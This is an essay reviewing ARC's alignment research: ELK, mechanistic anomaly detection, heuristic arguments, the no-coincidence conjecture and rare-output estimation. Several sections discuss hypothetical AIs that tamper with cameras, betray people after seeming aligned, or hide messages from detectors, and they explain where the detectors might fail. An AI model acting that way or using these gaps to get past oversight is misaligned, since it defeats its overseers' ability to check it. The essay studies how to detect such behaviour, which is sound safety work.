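The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a random smaller number a, divides aⁿ by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Primes always pass. Most other numbers fail within a few tries, but a few, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560.

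In the analogy, passing the test stands for a diamond that looks safe, primes for real safety, and Carmichael numbers for tampering. Suppose someone asks an AI for a large number that passes the test and also has another property. If that property is rare among primes but common among other numbers, the AI may well return a Carmichael number.

Better tests can separate the two. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, checks for unexpected square roots of 1. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If 561 were prime, the only such roots would be 1 and 560. But there is no obvious automatic way to get from the Fermat test to this one, and mathematicians had the weaker test for many years before they found a reliable one in the 1970s. Gradient descent might likewise learn a predictor that works like the Fermat test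 and never find the extra step that exposes tampering.

ARC knew of an efficient way to tell apart each pair of clearly different mechanisms it had considered. But for the general claim that such a way always exists, it guessed there was only about a 20 per cent chance that some precise version was both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. The claim would apply to every possible circuit, and it is hard to look for exceptions while nobody can define "different mechanism". ARC's 2024 proof about backdoors in general circuits added a formal reason for doubt, although it assumes an attacker who deliberately scrambles the program, which ordinary training may not do.

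If the claim is false, the older strategies fail too. Rewarding an honest reporter doesn't help if no efficient algorithm can recognise tampering, because training then has no honest reporter to find. ARC's fallbacks included making sensors so robust that deceiving them is harder than protecting the diamond, and designing sensors that an AI could deceive only by trying to, in the hope that the attempt would be detectable.

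It would have been easier to exclude the breaker's case under the 2021 rules, because a model that can't distinguish tampering from safety arguably doesn't know that its answer is wrong. ARC was reluctant to do this, which Lakatos would have called "monster-barring", because the AI could still disempower humanity and because people could use a concept as vague as "knowledge" to dismiss any failure they don't understand.

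### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC for a little more than a year and explained why he became sceptical of its plans in a series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. The second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), is mostly about false alarms. Suppose nobody in the trusted data ever used nanobots. A robber then sends a swarm of them to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so the diamond drops back into place. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that any definition would count this as the usual reason for the diamond looking safe but camera tampering as an unusual one.

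His colleagues agreed that a detector based only on past examples would sometimes flag harmless events. They expected such false alarms only in outlandish cases, while he thought a slightly different drill might be enough to cause one. He wasn't sure the disagreement meant anything, since nobody had an algorithm whose behaviour they could predict.

Filan had put a similar case to Xu, in which the devil appears and the AI can save the diamond only by beating him at chess. Xu conceded that this is probably a different mechanism from building a wall, and called the problem "the heart of the issue". He replied that the detector can ignore how the AI keeps the diamond safe and check only how the diamond comes to appear on camera. ARC had also argued in 2022 that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still outperform people. It added that when the worry is deceptive alignment, people could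 inspect whatever the detector flags. Neither point solves ELK, so ARC's answer depends mostly on the remedy with two instruments.

Matolcsi discusses a version of that remedy based on the fragility of tampering. If we remove half of an honest AI's actions, the robber may get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. If we remove half of a tampering AI's actions, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. He considered this a clever idea but listed several problems:

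- An AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras. Removing some of its actions would then tend to leave either all of the tampering or none of it.
- ARC might instead remove parts of the explanation, such as "the hired people will tamper with the first camera". Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An honest defence also depends on facts such as constant gravity, and he had no idea whether the picture would still be coherent without them.
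- A robber might attack the cameras too. If we remove half of an honest AI's defences, the robber can falsify half of the cameras, so the AI looks guilty. ARC acknowledged this problem and had no solution.

He suspected that ARC added this idea only after finding that the original plan failed on new situations, although he noted a precursor in the appendix to the 2022 post. That appendix is evidence against his suspicion, because it presents the problem and the two-instrument remedy together. His claim that nobody has connected the remedy to the theory of explanations is better supported, because ARC set the remedy aside at the time and he knew of no concrete proposal since.

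Matolcsi argued that when a deceptively aligned AI finally betrays people, it may be acting for its usual reason, to gain power. ARC's 2022 account partly answers this. During training, the AI's forecasts vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to be honest stays the same. When it betrays people, that decision changes too. Matolcsi accepted that there might be such a distinction between betrayal and normal behavior, but saw no reason why there had to be, or why it wouldn't also flag many harmless events as anomalies.

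To avoid arguing about what counts as an anomaly, ARC often worked on an easier problem called *safe distillation*. The detector has to flag cases where an untrustworthy fast model departs from what a trustworthy slow model would do, without running the slow model. Matolcsi's counterexample is a slow chess program that examines every possible continuation and a fast network that often chooses the same moves. He couldn't imagine how to match parts of the network to parts of the exhaustive search, so he was pessimistic even about this problem, where anomalies are precisely defined.

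### On the back burner

Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, confirmed part of this criticism in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). He writes that nobody has turned the hope of detecting "wrong reasons" into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He can't say how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it studies why models perform well.

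Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan. The main plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. This might deal with deceptive alignment, but people would still need a way to define a good outcome. Winer notes that anomaly detection would be valuable because it might distinguish a good world from one that only looks good through hacked cameras. ARC has therefore postponed the part of its plan that most directly concerns the SmartVault.

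The third test is whether a change follows from the programme's guiding idea, and the change of 2022 easily passes it. ARC had already singled out reasons for consistency in 2021, and it kept the intuition that the predictor's computation contains the answer. It had no decisive counterexample to some of the earlier penalties, but it doesn't seem to have changed its approach merely to escape one.

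The plan also included new claims, as the first test requires, including that a single check could catch both tampering and deceptive alignment and that different mechanisms can be told apart. It also proposed experiments on existing networks. For example, a language model may write a character who gets a fact wrong either because the model lacks the fact or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it. ARC argued that networks of the time posed hard problems of this kind but no hard instances of ELK.

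The plan does worst on the second test, whether anything has borne out those claims. The 2024 proofs cover hidden triggers but not tampering in general, and EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports experiments on language models in which no mechanistic method consistently beat simpler ones. Nobody can properly test the central hope until somebody states it exactly. The change of 2022 was a natural development of the 2021 report, but the later postponement looks more like a retreat from a stalled question. The retreat is defensible, because nobody can check a forecast against an explanation without first knowing what counts as an explanation.

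## Heuristic arguments and the no-coincidence principle

ARC hoped to define explanations using heuristic arguments, an idea from mathematics, where people often have good reasons to believe statements that nobody can prove. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether the rules for heuristic arguments could be as exact as the rules for proofs. If so, a computer might be able to check an explanation of a neural network's behaviour as it now checks a proof.

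### Counting twin primes

Their main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but it is easy to estimate how many there should be below a given number. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. The *presumption of independence* is the rule that if we know nothing about how two events are related, we multiply their probabilities. The chance that x and x + 2 are both prime is then about

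(1/ln x)².

At one million this is about 1 in 191. Applying that figure to every number below a million gives about 5,240 pairs. Smaller numbers are more often prime, so adding up (1/ln x)² separately for each x gives a higher estimate, about 6,250. This is still nearly a quarter below the true count of 8,169.

The two events are in fact related. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is prime then x + 2 is odd as well, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other small primes pull the other way. Independence implies that 3 divides neither number with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but the correct figure is 1/3, because x must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4. For any prime p above 2, the factor is

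(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)².

Together with the doubling, these factors multiply to about 1.32.

| Method | Twin prime pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| Independence, with one probability for all numbers | about 5,240 |
| Independence, with a separate probability for each number | about 6,250 |
| The same, corrected for divisibility by small primes | about 8,250 |
| True count | 8,169 |

The corrected estimate is only 1 per cent too high, but it is still not a proof. Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways in which it could be wrong. One is chance. The method predicts about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or two would not be surprising. The other is that somebody may notice a new connection. For example, the same rule gives a probability of 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of primes that are one apart. Once we notice that one of any two neighbouring numbers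 is even, we can see that the only such pair is 2 and 3. The rule's probabilities therefore account for chance but not for the possibility of a new argument.

The rule fails more subtly on the equation a³ + b³ = c³. It predicts that the equation almost surely has solutions in positive whole numbers, though rare ones. But an algebraic identity turns any solution into larger ones, and a careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to arise this way from smaller ones. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0.

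Euler conjectured in 1769 that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. The rule instead predicts infinitely many counterexamples, spread very thinly, and Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988. The smallest counterexample is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

### What an estimator should do

A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and checks whether the proof is valid. Christiano and colleagues wanted a similar program, a *heuristic estimator*, that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. It takes a set because one argument can undermine another, and it returns a guess even if the set is empty. It doesn't have to find the arguments itself.

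They listed six properties that such a program should have:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimates add up, so its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- If someone can prove that X is not negative, an argument based on that proof keeps the estimate from being negative.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change it either.
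- If no argument connects X and Y, its estimate of XY is its estimate of X times its estimate of Y.

They deliberately did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and nobody knows which. The estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises it to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the valid argument has made the estimate worse.

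Someone who wants to mislead can exploit this by choosing which facts to present. For some infinite sums, they can push the estimate as high as they like by revealing only positive terms. An opponent who reveals negative terms may not be able to stop this, because if a third of the terms have a factor of 2 and the rest a factor of −1, each argument for a higher total outweighs the reply. Christiano and colleagues had found this problem only in badly behaved quantities, but they accepted that it would call the whole project into question if it affected ordinary ones too.

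### Candidates that failed

They knew of no estimator with all six properties. A simple candidate returns the midpoint of the best proven lower and upper bounds. Let A and B be complicated quantities that equal 0 or 1. If all we can prove about AB is that it is 0 or 1, the candidate returns 1/2, though 1/4 would be more sensible. It also returns 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These four estimates sum to 2, but they should sum to 1, because exactly one of the four products is 1 and the rest are 0.

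Another candidate works on circuits, which are networks of logic gates that turn input bits into an output bit. It estimates how often the output is 1 for random inputs by treating the inputs to every gate as independent. In a small example with three input bits, it returns 30/64, or about 47 per cent, but the correct figure is 25 per cent. The estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input, so the independence assumption fails.

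A better method, *cumulant propagation*, keeps track of how quantities inside the circuit vary together. An argument for this estimator is a list of the relationships worth tracking, and the program assumes that all others are zero. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and so is that of Y and Z, but nobody has worked out the covariance of X and Z. The program estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as

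1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2,

which is impossible, because a square is never negative.

A good repair in this case is to assume that X and Z are related only through Y, which makes their covariance 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the estimate 0.42. But the same failure occurs with relationships among larger groups of variables, and Christiano and colleagues knew of no repair for those that a computer could carry out in a reasonable time. Replacing every negative estimate with zero would discard information, and the estimates would no longer sum correctly.

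### Errors that cannot be predicted

Two years later, in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) proposed a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before the program is given any arguments, it should estimate each digit at 4.5, for a total of 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. Once all twenty digits are proved, the estimate is the correct sum, 78. At the start, the program should also estimate its own later estimate at 90, because if it could predict a drop to 78, it should have returned 78 already.

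They write this as

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

where G is the estimator, Y the quantity, Π a set of arguments and Π′ a part of that set. They also wanted the error in one estimate to be uncorrelated with the program's estimates of other quantities, since any such correlation could be used to improve the estimate.

An estimator could satisfy the equation trivially, by using a special rule for questions about its own output. So Christiano, Hilton and their co-authors also tried an external standard, which requires an estimator's errors to average zero over a known range of problems and to be uncorrelated with a few simple predictors. They tested it on the average product of several related, normally distributed variables. They proved that meeting the standard exactly, even with a linear estimator, is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle whose solutions are easy to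 check. Computer scientists believe no efficient program can do that. Meeting the standard approximately was feasible under some assumptions, and they left the general case open.

### How much surprise is left

Random sampling also fits the definition of a heuristic estimator. If a circuit outputs 1 on 1,000 random inputs, it will very probably do so on the next one, but we still don't know why it outputs 1. Sampling works just as well on a circuit that someone has scrambled beyond understanding. ARC therefore wanted *deductive* estimators, which work forward from a circuit's structure to its behaviour, but it could not define exactly how they differ from sampling. Banning randomness is not enough, because a program could sample from a fixed list of inputs that only looks random.

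Even a proof may explain very little. Suppose a circuit with 20 input bits always outputs 1. If each output were a coin toss, the chance of this would be 1 in 2 to the power of 1,048,576, so the result carries about a million bits of surprise. Checking all 1,048,576 inputs would prove the result, but it would be just as surprising that every check gave 1.

Christiano and colleagues sketched a way to score explanations in 2022, which took the logarithm of the phenomenon's probability given the explanation and subtracted the explanation's length. ARC developed the idea in 2024 under the name *surprise accounting*:

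total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains once we have it.

A lower total means a better explanation. Checking every input to the circuit leaves no surprise but makes the explanation about a million bits long. Suppose the circuit's last gate outputs 1 if either of its two inputs is 1, and one of those inputs is always the opposite of the other. Pointing this out might take 50 bits and also leave no surprise. If an equally short explanation covered only half of the circuit's inputs, more than 500,000 bits of surprise would remain.

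This gives ARC a way to compare explanations that no person could read. The hard part is measuring the surprise in the explanation itself. Length is a crude measure of that surprise, as the 2022 paper acknowledged, because some steps of an argument are routine and others are coincidences.

### The no-coincidence principle

A score for explanations is useful only if good explanations exist. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, mathematicians believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although nobody has proved it. Their reasoning is that if 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits, there ought to be a reason, and some sign of it should have appeared in the first million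 digits.

The principle has some support from history. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that slightly more primes leave a remainder of 3 than of 1 when divided by 4. This is because the square of an odd prime always leaves a remainder of 1, so if primes and their powers taken together are split evenly between the two remainders, more of the primes alone must leave 3. Mathematicians can prove this bias only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about primes.

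Christiano and colleagues used the principle to predict that whenever people find a mathematical regularity by experiment, they will eventually find a heuristic argument for it, and that a thorough search will probably take months or years rather than decades. Chebyshev's bias fits the first part of this prediction better than the second, since its explanation came many decades later. Christiano and colleagues also sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They warned against taking this figure too seriously because, without formal rules, they could not tell how easily they might have found equally convincing arguments for false conjectures.

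Small coincidences need no reason. In an online discussion of the principle, Hilton explained that ARC weighs a coincidence against the length of its description. There are about 1,000 possibilities that take 10 bits to specify. If each has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, about ten will occur by luck. The principle applies only when such coincidences happen much more often than luck alone would produce.

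### ARC's conjecture about circuits

In 2025 ARC stated the principle exactly for one restricted setting, reversible circuits with 3n input and 3n output bits. A circuit is *reversible* if every gate is, so the output always determines the input. Such a circuit has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that a checking program V exists with the features below. V takes a circuit and a string of advice, and runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input size.

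- For every circuit that has property P, there is a string of advice, of length polynomial in the circuit's size, that makes V accept.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, there is no such string.

To see why P would be an outrageous coincidence, imagine that the circuit shuffles its inputs completely at random. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 1 in 2ⁿ of producing an output that does too. We should therefore expect 2ⁿ such cases. The chance of finding none is roughly

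(1 − 1/2ⁿ) to the power of 2²ⁿ ≈ e to the power of −2ⁿ.

If n is 10, there are about a million inputs and we expect 1,024 cases. The chance that there are none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. If n is 30, that chance is about 1 in 10 to the power of 466 million. ARC suggests building random circuits from n² layers of n gates, with 40,320 possible types of gate. For n = 30, this allows fewer than 10 to the power of 250,000 circuits, so we should not expect any of them to have property P by luck alone.

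Some circuits nevertheless have property P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because the final zeros become ones, which is obvious from the circuit's structure. According to the conjecture, every circuit with property P has some structure that a short string of advice can identify.

The advice doesn't have to be a proof. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and shuffles the rest without any visible pattern has property P with a probability of about 37 per cent. V has to accept every circuit that has the property, so this observation should be enough for it to accept, even though most such circuits lack the property.

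ARC's conjecture is related to, but weaker than, the claim that NP equals coNP, which is a famous open question. If the two were equal, then for any kind of puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, every puzzle with no solution would have a short proof that it has none. Most experts doubt this. Changing 99 per cent to 100 per cent in ARC's conjecture would make it equivalent to the claim that NP equals coNP.

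ARC reached this wording after two earlier versions failed. The first used ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. V could recognise these without advice by trying a few random inputs. Many natural kinds of random circuit also give the same output almost every time, so there would be nothing to explain. The second version used circuits that never output all zeros. V could no longer recognise these by sampling, but random ordinary circuits still didn't behave like random functions. Reversible circuits seem to solve that problem.

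The Alignment Research Center (ARC) redefined the coincidence each time because the rejected versions were too easy to satisfy or didn't describe a real coincidence. These revisions could look like monster-barring, but ARC was not saving the rejected versions from circuits that have no explanation. ARC says it would revise the conjecture again if sampling made it trivial. If the conjecture is false for a deeper reason, ARC may stop believing that neural networks have explanations in its sense, and change direction. Hilton said another reason to give up the conjecture would be if property P turned out to be common among random circuits.

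### From circuits to wide networks

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), which John Dunbar co-wrote, proposes adapting ARC's conjecture from reversible circuits to neural networks with randomly chosen weights and very wide layers. A conjecture of this kind requires random networks to behave like random functions, so that their outputs for different inputs are almost unrelated.

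Using a standard approximation for wide networks, Dunbar and his co-author found that this depends on the activation function, the simple function that each artificial neuron applies to its input. It happens exactly when that function is nonlinear and averages zero over inputs that follow a bell curve centred on zero. The S-shaped function tanh meets both conditions. The very common function that replaces negative numbers with zero averages about 0.4, so a network that uses it would need an adjustment.

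This brings the conjecture closer to the systems that ARC cares about, but the paper still concerns random networks, and ARC wants to explain trained ones. The dependence between outputs also shrinks only in proportion to 1/width, so making it exponentially small, as the counting argument for circuits would suggest, may require exponentially wide networks. The paper takes no position on whether its version of the conjecture is true.

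### The motte-and-bailey charge

A mathematician who spent about three months at ARC in 2024 came away thinking that the project rested on a motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. The modest claim was that simple statistical assumptions often work well in mathematics. The bold claim was that a single formal language could contain both statistical arguments and proofs. He thought the modest claim gave no support to the bold one, and noted that nobody expects a general theory of statistics and cats even though cats' colours also follow statistical patterns.

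He withdrew the charge in early 2025, after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He had missed the connection, which was the no-coincidence principle. A language that can express *all* the reasons why circuits behave in surprising ways has to combine both kinds of argument. One circuit may always output 0 because it checks cases of the Riemann hypothesis and would output 1 only if it found an exception. To explain that, we need to know whether the hypothesis is true. Another circuit may output 1 unusually often because its last layer contains more OR gates than AND gates. This explanation is statistical, because with random inputs an OR gate outputs 1 three quarters of the time and an AND gate only one quarter.

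He still sees two limits. He concludes that if the principle covers a general enough class of programs, some surprising behaviour will never have an explanation we can establish, because Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The second limit comes from cryptography. A circuit built with methods for computing on encrypted data can behave in a surprising way for a reason that nobody could find, or even check, without a secret key. He therefore doubts that heuristic arguments will help much against an AI that hides messages in its outputs.

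The cryptographic limit is a bigger problem for ARC's plans than for its conjecture. The conjecture requires only that suitable advice exists, and the secret key could be part of that advice. But to carry out its plans, ARC also has to find explanations, which Christiano has called the less likely of its two bets.

The mathematician's change of mind is good evidence that the project is coherent, because he had tried for months to make sense of it and failed, but it isn't evidence that the project works. He still thought ARC lacked results exciting enough to show that the approach is productive, and he recommended studying particular systems instead of universal questions about logic and cryptography. He also thought the twin primes were a misleading introduction, because deep results about them don't fit the picture of simple statistical and logical steps.

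### Proved, refuted or open

The conjecture passes the test of new content more clearly than anything ARC had proposed since 2021, because it is a precise claim that could be false. It also follows from ARC's later guiding idea that all computational phenomena have good explanations.

The results so far are modest. Before turning to circuits, ARC studied a version of the principle about counting triangles in random networks of points and lines. That version turned out to be true, but only because the setting was too simple to be interesting. An online post, *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, proves that with one plausible extra assumption the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself. If the assumption holds, someone could therefore refute the conjecture by refuting a stronger version. The personal notes *Refuting NCP* argue that the principle should hold for many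 systems that are roughly compressible, but not in general. They also list attempts to refute early versions, but their author marks these attempts as not counting.

Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture, and it may be a long time before anyone does. ARC thinks that if it is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. Refuting it without unproven assumptions would show that NP and coNP differ, which computer scientists have been trying to prove for decades. This is because if NP equalled coNP, V could check a short proof that the circuit has property P, and the conjecture would be true as long as that property is rare among random circuits. A more realistic refutation would assume that certain codes are unbreakable.

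The conjecture is therefore falsifiable in principle, but it is unlikely to be settled soon. A checking program that withstood determined attempts to fool it would be a more practical kind of support. ARC considers it realistic to find one but has not published any. The 2024 work on the six properties from 2022 added requirements and a proof of difficulty, but no estimator that meets them. An advantage of ARC's later work on estimating the behaviour of networks is that anyone can compare an estimate with the right answer.

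## Estimating a network's behaviour without sampling

In 2024 ARC began testing methods for estimating how often a neural network does something very rare. If a failure occurs once in a billion inputs, a million random samples will miss it 99.9 per cent of the time and give an estimate of zero. Sampling at that scale can therefore rarely distinguish it from a failure that occurs once in a trillion inputs.

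Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem *low probability estimation*. Rare failures matter because a system may handle far more inputs in use than in training, and because a malicious user can make a rare input common. Wu and Hilton also had deceptive alignment in mind. People could define an input distribution broad enough to give some small probability to anything the model might meet after training, then estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe on it.

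### The 2024 experiments

Wu and Hilton tested three small language models, with one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. For each model and kind of text, they chose up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words) that the model picks as the next token between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They found the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

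Two of the methods use *importance sampling*. They draw inputs from a different distribution, in which the model outputs the target token more often, and weight the samples to correct for the change. If a one-in-a-billion output appears in 1 per cent of the new samples, each appearance gets a weight of about one ten-millionth, because 0.01 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁹. The first method adjusts each position in the text separately. The second takes a random walk through possible texts, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

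The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary samples. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other, *quadratic logit decomposition*, records the network's final internal state on a set of inputs and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It assumes the parts are independent and pairs every first part with every second part. This way, 65,536 states yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to include a few examples of a one-in-a-billion output.

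Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A correct estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores about 1.4, and one ten times too low scores about 6.7, so the measure penalizes underestimates more. They also reported squared errors in the logarithm of the estimate. The last column of the table converts these into a typical factor by which the estimates were wrong.

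| Method | Loss, 1 layer | Loss, 2 layers | Loss, 4 layers | Typical factor, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5 |

Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates on all three models, but even the best method was typically wrong by a factor of five on the largest one. Quadratic logit decomposition improved only up to a point when given many more samples, and it remained less accurate than importance sampling. Its main problem was therefore the presumption of independence, which was wrong for these networks.

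ARC still preferred to develop the kind of method that did worse, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function with a 256-bit output. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate as 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Another drawback is that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to training it on the failures the search found, which developers already do.

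The scores make all the methods look somewhat better than they are. Many estimates were exactly zero, for which the loss is infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would have those probabilities in a real application. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero, and a new method that reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones, just as nine successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give a probability of one in a billion. Which method is best depends on what the estimate is for. When overestimates and underestimates are about equally bad, their method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates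 are much worse, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate.

### Matching sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) turned this work into a general goal. The yardstick is the error of ordinary sampling. If a network's output has a standard deviation of σ, the average of m random samples is typically wrong by about

σ / √m.

Halving the error of a sampling estimate takes four times as many samples. To estimate a one-in-a-billion probability to within about 10 per cent, we would need 100 billion samples.

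The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that analysing a network's structure can always do at least this well. ARC writes the estimator as G_M(θ, π, c, ε). Here M is the network's architecture and θ its weights. The string π is *advice*, a description of the network's structure that is at most proportional in length to the number of weights. The context c is a randomly chosen part of the input, and ε sets a computing budget equivalent to m = 1/ε² samples. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has some advice, for which three things hold:

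- The estimator takes no longer than running the network m times, apart from a constant factor.
- Its squared error, averaged over contexts, is no greater than the average of σ²/m.
- It is "mechanistic", which ARC explains but doesn't formally define.

An earlier version had no context, and ARC noticed that the advice could then contain the answer. With a context of 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ averages to estimate, which is far too many to write down in advance, so the advice has to describe something about the network that helps estimate most of them.

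To illustrate why this might be possible, ARC considers a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, where a simple argument predicts 50 per cent. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. Suppose only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. Given advice that identifies those ten bits, the estimator can check every combination and get the exact answer. If it has time to check only 512, it assumes 50 per cent for the rest, which is only slightly better than sampling. Because of cases like this, ARC conjectures that estimators can always match sampling, but hopes to beat it by a wide margin only on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

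The advice must also be possible to find. In a second version of the principle, an explaining algorithm tracks the network's training and builds up the advice in about the time the training takes. ARC's Michael Winer gives a reason from cryptography for tracking the training instead of inspecting the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, its structure might be visible only during training.

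### What makes an estimate mechanistic

Winer explains the word with an example from number theory. The Liouville function λ(i) is 1 if the whole number i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. We want its average over the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion).

Suppose we evaluate λ at 1,000 of these numbers and get 480 ones and 520 minus ones, so the values sum to −40. The sampling estimate is

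−40 / 1,000 = −0.04.

It relies on the assumption that the numbers we haven't checked resemble those we have. A mechanistic estimate starts from an argument instead. We presume that λ is 1 about half the time and that its value at one number tells us nothing about its value at another. The estimate for all the unchecked numbers is then 0, and the result is

−40 / 2³⁰ ≈ −0.00000004.

Both estimates use the same 1,000 values, but the sampling estimate divides their sum by 1,000, while the mechanistic estimate divides it by the total number of values. If λ behaves like a series of coin tosses, the true average is probably within a few hundred-thousandths of 0. The mechanistic estimate is then far more accurate than the sampling estimate, which is typically wrong by about 0.03.

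The mechanistic estimate would be very inaccurate if the presumptions were false. If λ were always 1, its average would be 1, but we would find 1,000 ones and still estimate about one in a million. ARC answers with the no-coincidence principle, which says that such a pattern would have a reason that someone could supply as advice. Winer notes that mathematicians have proved the first presumption about λ but not the second.

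Mechanistic estimators may use random numbers to decide what to check, but they must not assume that unchecked cases resemble checked ones, either for the whole network or for any part of it. Winer sees this as a protection against deceptive alignment, because the estimator does not assume that a model that behaves well whenever it is tested will also behave well in untested cases.

### Cumulant propagation through a network

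ARC's best result concerns the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic type of neural network. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple activation function to each number, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of such a network when its weights are random and its inputs follow a bell curve. Their estimator takes the weights of one particular network and never runs an input through it.

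They use cumulant propagation, which ARC proposed for circuits in 2022. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm has five steps.

1. Choose K, the highest order of cumulant to track.
2. Start with the inputs, which are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. All their other cumulants are 0.
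3. At each matrix multiplication, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the numbers that go into them. This step is exact, apart from any errors carried over from earlier layers.
4. At each activation function, approximate the function by a polynomial that fits well where the numbers are likely to fall, and use it to estimate the new cumulants.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 through the network, and return the estimated averages at the output.

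A small invented example shows why covariances matter. Suppose the first layer produces two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and with a covariance of 0.6. After ReLU, each has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, and their covariance is about 0.180. A neuron in the next layer subtracts one from the other, so the variance of its input is

0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.180 = 0.322,

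and the standard deviation is 0.568. If that input followed a bell curve, its average after ReLU would be 0.399 × 0.568 ≈ 0.227. Without the covariance, the estimate would be 0.329. The correct value is 0.178.

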